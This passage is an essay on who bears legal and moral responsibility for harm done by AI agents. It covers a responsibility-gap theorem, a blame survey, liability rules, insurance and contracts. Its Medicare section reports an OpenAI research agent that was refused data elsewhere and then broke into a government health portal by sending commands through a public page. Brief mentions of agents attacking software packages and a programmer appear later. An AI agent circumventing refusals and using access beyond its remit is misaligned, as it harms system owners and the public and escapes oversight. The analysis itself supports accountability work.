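Tibebu and Shemtaga reach the opposite conclusion to Kiener because they treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, and Kiener does not. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and machines influence one another. It gives each machine two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the smallest product of the two scores among the machines in the loop.

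The proof then takes three steps:

1. Nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with probability greater than 1 − Λ.
2. Nobody may bear more responsibility than she could predict, so c members can bear at most c × (1 − Λ) between them.
3. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/c.

With two machines and one person, c is 3 and the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each member can bear at most 20 per cent of the responsibility. The three together can bear at most 60 per cent, so at least 40 per cent belongs to nobody.

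Few real organisations are likely to reach that limit. If a machine's two scores are equal, both have to exceed 0.82, so more than four in five of its actions would be ones its supervisor would hardly ever choose, and a hospital would switch it off. In the paper's own examples, Λ is 0.175 for a hospital and 0.621 for a trading desk, both below the limit. A third example, from government, contains no loop. Ten per cent of the responsibility goes missing only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase the trading machines' autonomy.

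Even above the limit, the theorem relies on a rule that few people would accept. A person's share of responsibility cannot exceed their foresight, measured as the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew. If the chance that somebody falls on the landlord's unlit staircase is 5 per cent, his share is at most 5 per cent. Under ordinary morality and negligence law, it matters only whether he should have seen a real risk. By the theorem's measure, part of the responsibility for rare accidents would fall on nobody, even if no machines were involved. The paper avoids this by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1.

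The proof also allows only members of the loop to bear responsibility for what it produces, on the grounds that nobody outside can affect it. But in a real organisation, managers choose the permissions, developers choose the AI model, and either could install a spending cap. The formal model leaves them out because it holds the organisation's structure fixed. It also assumes that feedback dies down, which excludes a runaway loop like the one between the two booksellers.

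If no person takes part while the agents work, there is no mixed loop and the theorem doesn't apply. An organisation above the limit could therefore get below it by stopping its machines from adapting to their human reviewers, as Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend. This makes responsibility easier to assign but could make the machines worse at following corrections.

The theorem does show that if each share of responsibility has to rest on what one individual could predict, responsibility for some harms may not be fully assignable. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that this impossibility no longer holds if a group as a whole can be responsible. Law already works this way when it treats a company with thousands of employees as one defendant.

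### Whom ordinary people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional crime in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts to do so. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI and the user separately on scales from 0 to 100. The AI scored 78 for blame and the user 45. For ability to foresee the outcome, the AI scored 68 and the user 38.

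A second study, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions:

| Who decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Whoever chose the crime got most of the blame, even when the other party carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, it made little difference whether it also chose the goal. When an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants always judged the person to be the greater cause. In another version, the researchers added the developer, whom participants also rated as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and an agentic part that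 acts on the world, participants thought the agentic part contributed more.

The scores for cause in the middle row add up to about 130, so these participants did not divide a fixed total as the theorem requires. But adding the developer lowered the user's score, so they did not treat responsibility as unlimited either.

This result is a problem for victims, because the agent that people blame most has no money and cannot answer for the harm. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so jurors may bring the same intuitions to court. If they do, a developer or deployer could benefit from describing its agent as independent. However, the evidence comes from one invented crime in which everybody knew exactly who had decided what, which the parties in a real case usually dispute.

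### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password.

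The agent read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach during a review it had started partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, another 29 days later, on 10 September.

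What each party could foresee depends on the date. Before the breach on 18 June in the United States, OpenAI had seen an agent get internet access it should not have had, but its major incident had not yet happened. Even so, an agent that looks for figures on the open web will sooner or later be refused access to a page. Anyone deploying a model without its usual safeguards could have listed getting around such a refusal as a danger. Blocking the agent from sending commands to outside servers would have been a suitable precaution.

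Services Australia did not know about the agent, but it knew that hackers were a threat, and a human intruder could have used the same weakness. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several large Australian breaches since 2022, including one at the telephone company Optus that affected 9.5 million customers. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent's breach.

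By 12 August, OpenAI knew that a government server accepted commands from strangers, and only the government could fix it. The foreseeable harm was now that someone else would find the same weakness, and OpenAI could have guarded against this by emailing the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account, reports that the company meant to send a detailed report once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Nobody has reported that another intruder used the weakness in those 29 days, but OpenAI could not have known in advance that nobody would.

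The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email. So the government was slow too, although it took five days to confirm a fact that OpenAI had known for 29 days.

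### How one incident gives notice of the next

An incident changes what a careful person should expect. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure that its agents are cautious and break into an outside system once in ten million runs, but sees a 5 per cent chance that they are reckless and do so once in 10,000. Over 100,000 runs, it expects about 0.5 break-ins.

Then a break-in happens. Over 100,000 runs, at least one was almost certain if the agents are reckless, but had only about a 1 per cent chance if they are cautious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are reckless is now

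0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

The developer should expect about 8.4 break-ins in the next 100,000 runs, more than 16 times as many as before. In Learned Hand's terms, the probability of harm, P, has grown by that factor, so precautions that seemed too burdensome last month may now be justified. Even if the first incident was a surprise, the developer can't use that excuse for a second.

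An incident also makes a kind of harm easier to describe. "An agent misbehaves on the internet" suggests few precautions, while "an agent that meets a refusal gets round it by running commands on the server" suggests blocking such commands. Investigators also learn where to look, as when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to the Medicare breach. By November OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to Dickinson Wright.

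People can learn about the risks of AI agents from an incident only if they know that agents were involved. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public site where programmers share code, to suspend new sign-ups. Outside researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. If the researchers are right, the public could see the attack a month before the Medicare breach but could not tell from it that agents were doing such things.

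A company that searches its old records may find evidence that a court can use against it, while one that never looks can say that it didn't know. OpenAI, for example, reviewed billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. Negligence law partly addresses this problem because courts ask what a defendant should have known, but it is hard to prove what an unread transcript would have shown. A legal duty to search and report would put careful and careless companies in the same position.

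### Paying without proof of foresight

Some remedies, such as strict liability, don't depend on what anyone foresaw. Suppose an agent earns a company £300,000 a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, causes £400,000 of harm to outsiders. Under negligence law, the company keeps its profit because it took reasonable care, and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company loses £100,000 a year, so it will withdraw the agent or look for a better precaution. It needs only a rough estimate of the total harm and doesn't have to predict how each accident will happen.

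Strict liability doesn't settle which company should pay the clinic's patient. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, a rule that lets courts hold several defendants liable together for one indivisible harm. The patient can collect the full sum from any one of the companies, which can then recover part of it from the others. This deals with much of Kiener's dilemma.

Computer crime laws are a poor substitute because, as Dickinson Wright notes, in the United States they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to attribute to a company that did not know what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would expose both the builders and the operators of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

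An older model is the law of dogs. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, developed what he calls the canine agentic framework with Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph. It sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone controls them and can answer for them. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* he gives an example of each kind:

- Air Canada's chatbot was a Pomeranian, with little power to do harm and a clear owner.
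- A military AI system is a pit bull, dangerous but owned.
- The agent that attacked a volunteer programmer was a fox, without an owner but not very dangerous.
- An agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets, and that nobody controls, is a wolf.

The framework is helpful because it separates how large a danger is from how hard it is to find a defendant. But some of the agents compared to wild animals do have owners. The agent that attacked the volunteer had an anonymous operator. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* presents the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI ran those agents and has said so. In both cases the problem was tracing the owner.

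Weinstock proposes "dog tags" for this, standard data that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. With a tag, Services Australia would have known whom to call in June if it had noticed the intrusion. But an agent that bypasses a password may also remove its tag, so ordinary software outside the model would have to attach the tag, or hosts would have to refuse agents without one. Weinstock also worries about thousands of layers of agents instructing one another until nobody can trace an effect to a person. In those cases, he suggests making the agent itself legally liable, as a corporation is. That would help a victim only if somebody had given the agent money beforehand.

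Under the old common law on dog bites, which survives in some American states, the owner of a tame animal is strictly liable for a bite only if he knew the animal was dangerous, often from an earlier bite. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable from the first bite. If this rule applied to AI agents, whether they counted as tame would decide who pays for the first incident. After a report like OpenAI's, the developer would know of the danger and be strictly liable either way.

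Insurance can pay victims even when the party at fault has no money. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a loss of £100,000. Together they can expect ten losses a year, or £1 million, so a premium of £1,000 each covers the average year. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once in one year out of 100, the average loss is still £1 million a year, but the pool owes £100 million in the year of the failure. According to Harvard Magazine, Weinstock suggests pools funded by industry, government compensation funds and shared liability for agents that nobody can trace. A government fund could cover the bad year, though taxpayers would then bear part of the risk.

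Incident reporting compensates nobody, but it spreads the facts that the other remedies use. Insurers need failure rates, and the clinic's mistake would end soon after the first report if the tool provider received it. Australia's information regulator proposed a register and a single portal for adverse incidents involving AI that the government deploys (OAIC, 2025). The proposal would not have covered a private company's agent breaking into a government server. A better rule would cover any agent and require developers to send the host a short warning as soon as they find a weakness, and a full account later. Hosts would need to check the inbox for these warnings more than once a day.

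### Contracts that move the risk

Contracts can push the cost in the opposite direction. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. A provider can defend such a clause on the grounds that it can't see how customers use the agent, can't set their permissions, and would have to charge everyone more to cover the least careful customers.

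The defence works for harms the customer is best placed to foresee. A company that gives its agent unlimited authority to pay should bear the resulting losses. The defence works badly for model faults that appear once in 100,000 runs, because a single customer will probably never have seen one and can't correct it. A provider that doesn't pay for such faults also has less reason to warn people about them. A more sensible clause would make the customer responsible for permissions and supervision, and the provider responsible for known faults it had not disclosed.

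The clause is harsher when an employee connects an agent without permission, because the employer may then have accepted sole responsibility for a system it doesn't know it has.

Such terms bind only those who agree to them. The allergic patient has no contract with the developer, so she can still sue it for her injury. The clause affects only which company bears the loss in the end, and if the clinic is a small business without insurance, it may be unable to reimburse anyone.
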